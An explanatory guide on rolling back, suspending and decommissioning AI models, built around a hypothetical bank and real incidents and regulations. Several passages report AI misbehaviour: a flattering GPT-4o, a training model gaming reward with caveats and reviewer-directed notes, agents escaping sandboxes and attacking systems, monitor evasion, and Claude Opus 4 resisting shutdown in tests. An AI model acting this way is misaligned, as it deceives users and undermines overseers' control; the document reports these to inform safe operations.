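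Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post of 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

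The conditions were good for a rollback. The earlier version had served the same people only days before, and customers had little time to adapt to the new one. OpenAI could also roll back the model before it understood the fault. After the rollback, it published an early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have encouraged flattery in combination. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

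The main delay before the rollback was in recognising the fault. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

A developer can also roll back a model that is still in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Staff returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) from before it had learned these habits. They also changed the training tasks, since the model might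 otherwise have relearned the habits within another three days.

### When going back fails

A rollback can't help if the fault comes from a change outside the model. Suppose the bank's June model caught 90% of June's frauds, while its October model catches 80% of October's. If staff run both on last week's confirmed cases, they may find that the June model now catches only 65%, because it wasn't trained on the new streaming frauds. With stored versions and data, this comparison may take an hour, and the bank should run it before any non-emergency rollback.

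The other obstacle is that the rest of the system may have adapted to the new version, like the spending models that worked only in matching pairs. The best-documented example of the damage this can cause involves ordinary software. Knight Capital, a US trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a 45-minute error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated.

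The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error to 27 July, when Knight began installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. The new code used a marker on customers' orders, called a flag, to start a new trading function. On the server he missed, the same flag started Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed.

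Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the flag and kept sending them to the exchanges after they had been filled. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

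While these trades continued, Knight's staff looked for the cause on the live system. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had in effect rolled back its code without changing the orders to match. A bank would make the same mistake if it restored an old model without the old code that prepares its inputs.

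Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the trades without any diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight lacked the clear guidance its technology staff needed on when to do this. Knight also had no limit that would stop orders automatically. One account that held many of the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them.

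Stopping the orders did not undo the trades already made. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought by mistake and $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning. It lost $460 million on those positions. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### Suspending a model when there is nothing to go back to

Manage 2.4 of the AI RMF covers suspending systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. An organisation should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" such a system, and people who know that this is their job. The bank could treat these as three degrees of suspension: investigators override the model's decisions, the model keeps scoring payments without affecting customers, or staff turn it off. The second option is often useful because the bank keeps collecting evidence about the fault.

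NIST's online playbook for the AI RMF suggests rolling back or suspending a model when the risk exceeds what the organisation has decided to tolerate, or when staff can't find a timely remedy. It also recommends having backup systems, keeping material for later investigation, and setting criteria for returning the system to service.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to deactivate a model in April 2020. The model, developed by the health software company Epic Systems, produced a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid-19 changed the mix of patients, the model began to raise false alarms. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of the virus.

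A rollback would probably have been useless here, because no update had caused the fault and earlier versions would have learned the same relation between fever and sepsis. Retraining would have needed records of Covid patients, which hardly existed in the first weeks of the pandemic. The hospital could fall back on doctors and nurses to diagnose sepsis, but they had to manage without the alert when they were busiest. The brief account doesn't measure whether patients did better after the alert stopped.

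### Shutdown and restart for AI agents

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes uninstructed actions.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want organisations to have shutdown policies for failures of controls and monitors as well as for unintended actions. If the program that monitors the bank's refund agent crashes, the bank should therefore consider stopping the agent even if it seems to be working properly, because nobody would know if it made a mistake. An organisation should also pause similar agents and check whether they were involved in the incident, since they may have the same weakness.

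According to National Law Review's summary, the evidence to keep includes the model's parameters, its environment, time-stamped logs and the actions that controls rejected. Rejected actions show what the agent tried to do, but they are easy to overlook because they had no effect. People should verify the main facts. If investigators use an AI model to help, the agencies suggest one from a different family, which is less likely to miss the same things as the agent.

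Before a restart, staff rebuild the system from versions they know to be sound and confirm that the monitoring, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the organisation records the decision and the risk accepted. It also notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target.

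Restarting after an incident in training carries the extra risk that the model will learn to avoid the monitor, which may happen if developers penalise it whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving. The agencies therefore advise that recovery should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. For this reason, Anthropic adapted one of its monitors when it restarted training in August 2026.

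A successful replay shows only that the organisation can catch the same incident again. Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC criticised the firm for making changes that would prevent only that problem, without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders. An organisation that replays an incident should also vary it, as it would reword a question to a chatbot.

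### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Both companies repeatedly paused part of their work in 2026. Most of these pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The tasks and the software around them are called environments.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post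 *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. It then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it restarted training on 1 October.

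Anthropic's pauses had several causes. Its April freeze came after it had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, and its August pauses came after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the delay announced on 30 November will last at least six weeks. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

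| Company and month | What stopped | How long | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | All changes to its main training environments | About a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| Anthropic, June | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | The US government lifted its export controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
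| Anthropic, August | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most training; some environments were still off on 31 August | New monitoring and, for some environments, a manual review |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Less than two weeks | Repaired flaws and no internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Its latest model | At least six weeks; still in force in early December | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress by January |

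Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments and put those back into use only after they were repaired. It admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. The condition for ending the November delay is vaguer, because "satisfied" could mean many things, but it does allow the company to wait longer than six weeks.

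Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times.

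There may have been other pauses. Before the November announcement, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market launch that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It is unclear whether the filing and the announcement concern the same model.

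OpenAI also restarted a model gradually after stopping its internal use. It restored limited access to the model, which works on long tasks, under cautious controls that it later adjusted. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks. That is encouraging, but a few weeks is a short time to look for rare behaviour.

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts may be the most useful detail for other organisations. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which someone has to show that a system is faulty before anyone may stop it. The monitoring takes a lot of computing, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it covers.

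OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a problem, so an incident could continue for about an hour before the pause, longer than the 45 minutes over which Knight Capital made its losses. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. A system that can do serious damage within minutes therefore needs an automatic stop. The bank might switch to its fallback automatically if the model blocks more than five times the normal number of cards in ten minutes, and let people decide about slower faults.

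These cases are a limited guide to suspending a service because only the June suspension took a released model away from its users. In the other cases, the public could keep using existing models, and the main effect on the companies was delay. A bank that stops its fraud model, by contrast, still has to decide whether to approve the payments that arrive every second.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

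Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements will have to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that have it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The provider will also have to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. A rollback could count as a correction if the earlier version met the requirements.

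Article 26 also places a duty on users. For example, an employer with reason to think that a CV screener presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, even if the employer followed the instructions.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet have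 all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

The provider also has to investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who repair a fault by overwriting the old version could break this rule without meaning to. Keeping the faulty version intact while the fallback is in use avoids the problem.

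Article 20 is among the postponed duties, so it will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 is in a different chapter, with an original date of 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are also postponed, so it will probably have little effect until Article 20 applies. Neither article is likely to cover the bank's fraud model.

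### The harm of switching off

Suspending a faulty model can also harm people, and this harm is easy to miss because the model is no longer running when it happens. Suppose the bank's model has declined and catches 160 of 200 frauds a week, while the fallback rule catches 110. Turning the model off lets through another 50 frauds a week. Suspension may still be right, for instance if the model is freezing the accounts of thousands of honest customers, but the bank should compare the faulty model with the actual fallback, not with a working model.

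Investigators can remain overloaded after the suspension ends. If the fallback holds 3,000 payments a day for review and the investigators can handle 2,000, then 3,000 payments are waiting after three days. If the repaired model sends them 1,500 a day, they can clear only 500 of the backlog each day, so clearing it takes another six days. The bank could borrow staff from other departments, but only if they already have the training and access rights.

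Even experienced investigators may be out of practice at judging payments without the model's scores, and those who joined the bank after it introduced the model may never have done so. A written procedure helps less than regular practice, so the bank could have each investigator work through a few cases without scores every month. This would also give the bank a rough estimate of how well investigators would do during a suspension.

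Restarting a suspended model can also cause errors. A bank's fraud model may use each customer's average spending over the past 30 days, which another program updates after every payment. If that program stops with the model, the averages will be out of date when the model returns, and it may block customers who have started buying Christmas presents. The bank should keep updating such inputs during the suspension or refresh them before the restart.

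Regulators expect banks to prepare for this. The examiners' framework that the OCC published in November 2026 includes resilience among its six main concerns, meaning the ability to contain and recover from an AI failure while critical business continues. In May, security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave similar advice about AI agents, telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage that TinyFish quotes. For the bank, this could mean employing more investigators than it needs on an ordinary day. The extra investigators would look like an unnecessary expense in most years, and managers under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut them once the model had worked well for a long time.

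## Decommissioning a model for good

If the bank decides not to restart a suspended model, it has to decommission it, which takes much longer than switching it off.

### Reasons for permanent removal

The first reason to retire a model is that repairing it would cost more than the repair would save. Suppose the fraud model needs a $300,000 redesign, and the bank plans to replace its whole payment system in two years. If the redesigned model would save $100,000 a year more than the fallback, the bank would recover only $200,000 before the replacement. It should keep the fallback and retire the model, regardless of how much it has already spent on the model.

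A model may also lose its purpose, as when a bank that uses one to read cheques stops accepting them. Leaving it running is risky because it still has access to customer data and probably nobody is watching it. Sometimes the law forbids the use. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, so an employer can't make a banned system legal by improving its accuracy. Finally, the supplier may stop supporting the model or turn it off.

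NIST's playbook for the AI RMF, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, adds cases where the organisation lacks the capacity to make a repair or where the repair would still not meet legal requirements. NIST uses one list for both temporary and permanent removal, so the bank has to choose between them itself. It could ask what would have to happen for the model to return to use. If nobody can name anything likely, the bank should decommission it.

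### What the frameworks ask for

Govern 1.7, the AI RMF's subcategory on decommissioning, calls for procedures that phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. NIST explains in the playbook that indiscriminate deletion can increase risk, for example if investigators later need the model. A decommissioning policy typically covers users' concerns, business continuity, connected systems, legal duties to keep data, possible investigations and the move to a replacement. The organisation should also decide where to store the retired model and for how long.

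In its generative AI profile of July 2024, NIST adds that organisations should be able to deactivate these systems when necessary, and lists factors to consider when decommissioning one. They can be illustrated with the bank's chatbot:

- *Data retention:* the bank may have a legal duty to keep some conversations.
- *Data security, including leakage after decommissioning:* saved conversations may remain on a server that nobody updates any more.
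- *Dependencies:* the call centre's software may use the chatbot's summaries.
- *Open-source data or models:* other people may hold copies of a component that the bank is retiring.
- *Users' emotional entanglement:* some customers may have become attached to the chatbot, though this is likelier with a companion app.

The security RMF covers the same event in Task M-7, system disposal, the last task in its monitoring step. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* makes the system's owner primarily responsible for a disposal strategy. The work includes clearing storage media, keeping required records, updating the inventory and notifying users. The organisation also reviews *inherited controls*, which are safeguards that one system gets from another. If the chatbot relies on the fraud system's logging service, shutting down the fraud system would leave the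 chatbot without logs. The task also applies to parts of a system, so it covers a bank that replaces only the model.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Decommission*, treats decommissioning as a separate stage of the AI life cycle and applies it to the whole production system. A bank that deletes its fraud model but keeps buying the merchant category data the model used has not finished decommissioning the system.

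In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) mostly select the items from NIST's guidance on Govern 1.7 that are most useful to developers of general-purpose models. They also warn that developers who publish a model's parameters, or let them leak, effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with those parameters.

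### From the first search to the last check

The bank starts by finding everyone who uses the model's output. Staff should search at least a full year of request logs, because a search of the last 30 days has only a one-in-three chance of finding a program that requests scores once every 90 days. Request logs don't show undeclared users who read old scores from a file, so staff also need to check who opens that file. The US General Services Administration (GSA) includes test versions, system accounts and network devices in its search, and reviews contracts for expiry and renewal dates.

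The bank then announces a retirement date that gives the slowest department time to test the replacement. Until then, it runs both models. The replacement makes the decisions, and the old model keeps scoring so that staff can compare the two and switch back if necessary. This overlap should last long enough for late fraud reports to arrive and for every regular job to run at least once.

Next, the bank cuts access in stages. It refuses new users, then turns off the old model for an hour, later for a day, and finally for good. Engineers call the temporary shutdowns *brownouts*, and the people who complain during one are often users the bank missed in its search. Some programs won't report an error when the model is off. One that treats a missing score as zero, for example, will let every payment through as safe, so staff should test how each known program reacts before the first brownout.

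The bank must also *revoke credentials*, which means cancelling the keys and accounts that programs use to reach the model and that the model uses to reach other systems. NHIMG, a group that specialises in software accounts, thinks decommissioning most often fails in shared cloud services and systems of agents. Shared credentials, inherited permissions and automatic triggers can keep a "mostly retired" system working. For example, if the bank's old refund agent shares a key with its replacement, the bank can't cancel the key without stopping both. An engineer may therefore leave the key active, and a forgotten scheduled job could restart the old agent, which could still issue refunds. The replacement should have its own key from the start.

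New Zealand's security agency, GCSB (2025), ends its decommissioning procedures with an audit, a final sign-off and a review to find anything staff overlooked. The bank could keep the model's old network address for a year and run a small program there that refuses every request and records who sent it. Staff would check the record after a month, after each quarter and after the year-end accounts. They should also check the supplier's invoices, because a charge for a retired model means something is still calling it.

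### What to keep and what to delete

If the bank deletes everything, it can't explain an old decision, investigate a fault or go back to the model if the replacement fails. Keeping everything leaves it with more personal data to protect, and an attacker who steals the old model could use it to practise evading the new one. The bank can ease this trade-off by deciding separately whether to keep each item.

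| Item | Why keep it | Why delete it | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and the code that prepares inputs | To rerun a disputed decision or return to the model | The parameters may reveal training data | Keep one encrypted copy offline until the period for disputes ends |
| Training data | To trace an error or a bias | It contains many customers' details | Keep a description, and delete the records when the law requires or no one needs them |
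| Logs of decisions | To answer complaints and investigators | They contain sensitive details | Keep them for the legal period and limit who may read them |
| Credentials | To show what the system could reach | A working key is a way in for attackers | Keep a list of the accounts, but disable them all |

The NIST playbook includes usernames and passwords among the items an organisation may have to preserve to understand or run a retired system. A list of disabled accounts is usually enough to understand the system, and staff can create new accounts if they need to run it.

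Deleting a file usually leaves its data on the disk until something overwrites it. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. One method, *cryptographic erase*, is to store the data encrypted and later destroy the key. This also makes backups unreadable, provided they contain only encrypted data and nobody has copied the key.

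A regulator can order an organisation to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, along with some of the photos. An organisation that kept a rollback copy of a model after such an order would be violating the order.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the parameters of all its publicly released models, and of models it puts into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will write a report and interview the model about its development and use. It will record any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them.

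Anthropic's reasons include research on past models and the needs of users who value a particular one. It is also concerned about safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement and, when the scenario offered no other option, sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

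Storing parameters is cheap, but the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic has made an exception by keeping Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model and developers can request access, but the company has not promised the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models.

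A supplier preserving a retired model is of limited help to the companies that used it. If someone complains in 2028 about an answer a bank's chatbot gave in 2026, Anthropic may still have the model behind it, but the bank probably can't run it. The bank needs its own records of the question, the documents the chatbot retrieved, the answer and the exact model version.

### When users object

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and some found the new model cold. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by 10 August, Sam Altman had said GPT-4o would return. He wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work "was a mistake". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*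 (2025) reports that he announced the model's return on 12 August.

The second retirement went more slowly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work and preferred the model's warmth. The company had since let users adjust the warmth of newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

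The 0.1% figure probably understates the objections. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the figure covers all users, the share among people who could choose the model must have been higher.

Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the company automatically moved existing conversations and customised chatbots to newer models. This kept them working, but instructions written for GPT-4o then ran on a model they had not been tested with.

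VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI had already rolled back one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. But it doesn't apply to users who had a working procedure and lost it overnight. More notice and a parallel run would have helped them. People who are emotionally attached may still be upset after six months' notice, so a company with many such users should also tell them what will change and where to find support.

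### Parameters that nobody can recall

A company can retire a model completely only if it controls every copy. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the parameters of its language model LLaMA. About a week later, someone posted a link to the parameters on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on private computers.

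A developer that deliberately publishes a model's parameters can stop hosting them, announce a fault and release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend precautions before publication. With *structured access*, people use the model through a service the developer controls. With *staged release*, the developer may find a serious fault while it can still withdraw the model. Neither precaution helps once the parameters are public, so a bank that publishes a fraud model for other banks should assume that criminals will be able to study it indefinitely.

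### When the supplier sets the date

The time a bank has to replace a rented model depends on the supplier. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. For example, on 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement.

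If the bank needs eight weeks to test and approve a replacement, sixty days leaves only four days to spare, and one failed test could use them up. The bank can start earlier, because Anthropic publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that date is 28 September 2027. A model may remain active after its date. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 October 2026, and the model was still active in early December. The bank could begin testing a replacement about three months before the published date.

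An organization also needs to find where it uses the model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by access key, which can reveal a forgotten program that still uses the model. Anthropic emails retirement notices to customers who use the model through its own interface, but those who use a cloud platform have to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version set their own schedules, so a model may disappear from one service before another.

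A replacement model may reject the *temperature* setting, which developers have often used to make a model's answers more or less varied. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a program changes it from the default, and the latest version of the interface no longer includes the setting. A bank that used a low temperature to keep its chatbot's answers consistent would have to use instructions instead and test the result.

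The supplier may also retire the tools for managing the change. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its evaluation service, agent-building tool and store of reusable prompts on 30 November. A bank that had kept its only set of test questions there would have had to move them before it could test a new model properly. It is safer to keep prompts, tests and past results in the bank's own systems.

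Large customers may be able to negotiate a longer notice period or temporary access to an old model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations keep using some older models in ChatGPT for a limited time. But a contract can't guarantee access if a government orders the supplier to stop, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. The bank therefore still needs a fallback that doesn't depend on that supplier.

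The bank could instead run a model with published parameters on its own machines. The developer can't withdraw the bank's copy, for the same reason that Meta couldn't recall LLaMA. But the bank has to provide the computers, install any security fixes and decide for itself when the model is too old to keep.

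## Choosing between retraining, patching and taking the model offline

When its fraud model fails, a well-prepared bank can usually combine responses. It might patch the model today, retrain it over the next ten days and keep the fallback ready in case things get worse. Much of the choice is therefore about what should score payments while engineers work on a lasting fix.

The AI RMF calls for a decision but gives no method for reaching one. Under Manage 1.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation determines whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its deployment should proceed. Under Manage 1.2, it ranks risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. The procedure below is one possible method, though no NIST document prescribes it. It consists of six questions followed by a comparison of costs.

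### Six questions, in order

1. *Is it lawful to keep using the model?* Govern 1.1 expects an organisation to understand, manage and document its legal duties. If a fault makes a CV screener reject qualified women, for instance, the employer may be breaking discrimination law every day the screener runs. If continued use is unlawful, the organisation has to stop, whatever that costs.

2. *Could the harm be severe or irreversible?* The bank can put most wrongly refused payments right within an hour. An agent that can send money abroad may do harm that nobody can undo, so the bank should remove that permission at once, even if the agent keeps its other tasks.

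3. *Does anyone know the cause?* If not, retraining is a guess. The bank should start with responses that work whatever the cause, such as the fallback or a limit on large payments.

4. *Is the fallback safer than the faulty model?* Staff should answer this from a recent test of the fallback, because people tend to assume that an older or simpler method is safe.

5. *How long will each repair take?* The estimate should include testing, approval and a staged release as well as the training itself.

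6. *What else would the repair disturb?* The dependency map shows which downstream components to test with the repaired model.

The questions about law and severe harm come first because the answer to either can settle the decision without any calculation. A manager who starts with the cost of stopping already has a reason to keep the model running before the legal advice arrives. The answers to the remaining questions provide the figures for comparing the options.

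Saul wants such decisions prepared in advance. He would decide who can approve a response based on the fault's effect on the business as well as how serious it looks to engineers. A missing field in a data feed may look trivial but cost the bank $100,000 a day. He also asks teams to work out the cost of doing nothing, which is easy to forget because nobody has to propose it.

### The cost of each option

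The bank can compare its options by estimating the expected cost of each one, meaning the average cost if it faced the same decision many times:

expected cost = direct cost + (days until repaired × daily loss meanwhile) + (probability × cost of side damage) + (probability × cost of a severe event)

The direct cost covers staff and computing. Side damage is harm to other components, for example when the new scores cause a case-ranking model to rank cases wrongly. A severe event is a rare, very large loss.

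Suppose criminals attempt $500,000 of fraud a day. The model used to stop 80% of it, so the bank lost $100,000 a day and treated that as normal. The model now stops 60%, and the loss has risen to $200,000 a day. The comparison counts only the extra $100,000, because the bank would have lost the rest even if the model had kept working as before.

Retraining will take ten days and cost $50,000. The new version has a 20% chance of causing $600,000 of damage downstream, which adds an expected $120,000. During retraining, the bank can leave the faulty model running, patch it, or switch it off and use fixed rules. The patch would take effect on day two and cut the extra loss to $80,000 a day, including the cost of refusing honest customers. The fixed rules would stop 50% of the fraud, for an extra loss of $150,000 a day.

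| While the bank retrains | Direct cost | Extra losses over ten days | Expected side damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty model runs | $50,000 | 10 × $100,000 = $1,000,000 | $120,000 | $1.17 million |
| The faulty model runs with a patch from day two | $50,000 | $100,000 + 9 × $80,000 = $820,000 | $120,000 | $0.99 million |
| The model is off and fixed rules decide | $50,000 | 10 × $150,000 = $1,500,000 | $120,000 | $1.67 million |

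The patch is the cheapest choice. Switching the model off costs the most because the rules perform worse than the faulty model. The true gap is probably wider, since the figure for the rules leaves out the cost of refusing honest customers. If those refusals cost $20,000 a day, switching off would cost $1.87 million in total.

The side damage is the same in every row because each option ends with the same retrained model. It therefore doesn't affect what to do in the meantime, but it does affect how long to test. Suppose an extra day of tests on the whole chain would cut the chance of damage from 20% to 5%, saving an expected $90,000. With the patch in place, the extra day adds $80,000 of losses, so the tests are just worth doing. With the model off, the extra day costs $150,000, which is more than the tests would save.

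The formula can also show whether to retrain at all. If the bank kept the patch and never retrained, it would go on losing $80,000 a day. Retraining costs $170,000, including the expected side damage, so it pays for itself just over two days after release.

### Adding the chance of a severe event

The calculations so far exclude rare disasters. Suppose that each day the faulty model runs has a probability *q* of causing a $20 million loss, perhaps because a criminal gang finds a kind of transfer that the model always approves. Fixed rules would not have this weakness, and the patch does not remove it.

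Over ten days, the severe event adds about 10 × *q* × $20 million to the cost of running the model. Switching off costs $680,000 more than the patch, so the two are equal when

*q* = $680,000 / (10 × $20 million) = 0.34%

If *q* is higher than that, the bank should switch the model off. A daily chance of 0.34% means about one such loss every 300 days, so a danger most people would call remote can outweigh the savings from a cheaper option.

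If the patch also halved the daily chance from day two, the bank could keep the model running until *q* reached about 0.62%. If only transfers above $50,000 could cause the large loss, the bank could send those to investigators and let the model handle the rest, which might well be better than any option in the table.

### Which estimates matter most

The bank will be unsure of nearly every number, so it helps to vary one at a time and see whether the decision changes. The next table varies the share of fraud that the fallback stops, and then the time that retraining takes.

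| Change | Patch | Model off | Switching off wins when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fallback stops 50%, ten days) | $0.99 million | $1.67 million | 0.34% |
| Fallback stops 40% | $0.99 million | $2.17 million | 0.59% |
| Fallback stops 60% | $0.99 million | $1.17 million | 0.09% |
| Fallback stops 65% | $0.99 million | $0.92 million | 0% (it is already cheaper) |
| Retraining takes 5 days | $0.59 million | $0.92 million | 0.33% |
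| Retraining takes 20 days | $1.79 million | $3.17 million | about 0.35% |

A longer repair greatly increases the expected losses from both options but hardly affects the choice between them. Each additional day brings more fraud if the model is off and another chance of disaster if it is on, and the expected losses from each grow at almost the same rate. An error of several days in the estimated repair time would not lead managers to the wrong choice here, although this estimate is often what they argue about longest.

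The quality of the fallback rules matters far more. If they stopped 60% of the fraud instead of 50%, a daily chance of 0.1% would justify switching off. The bank therefore needs to measure their success rate precisely, which takes more than a small test. If the rules stopped 100 of 200 known frauds in a trial, their true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 57%, which would put the switching point anywhere from about 0.5% down to 0.2%.

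### When the bank cannot supply the numbers

*An unknown cause* makes the comparison unreliable, because the comparison assumes that retraining will work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the fault is in a data feed, and that the bank would discover this only after ten days and need another ten to fix it. With the patch in place, this adds an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 × $80,000, or $240,000, not counting the cost of the second repair. Delaying the retraining by a day to look for the cause costs $80,000, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that expected cost by more than a third.

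A fault that nobody understands may also do more harm in future than it has so far. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier flights had shown signs of erosion without a disaster, but Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem.

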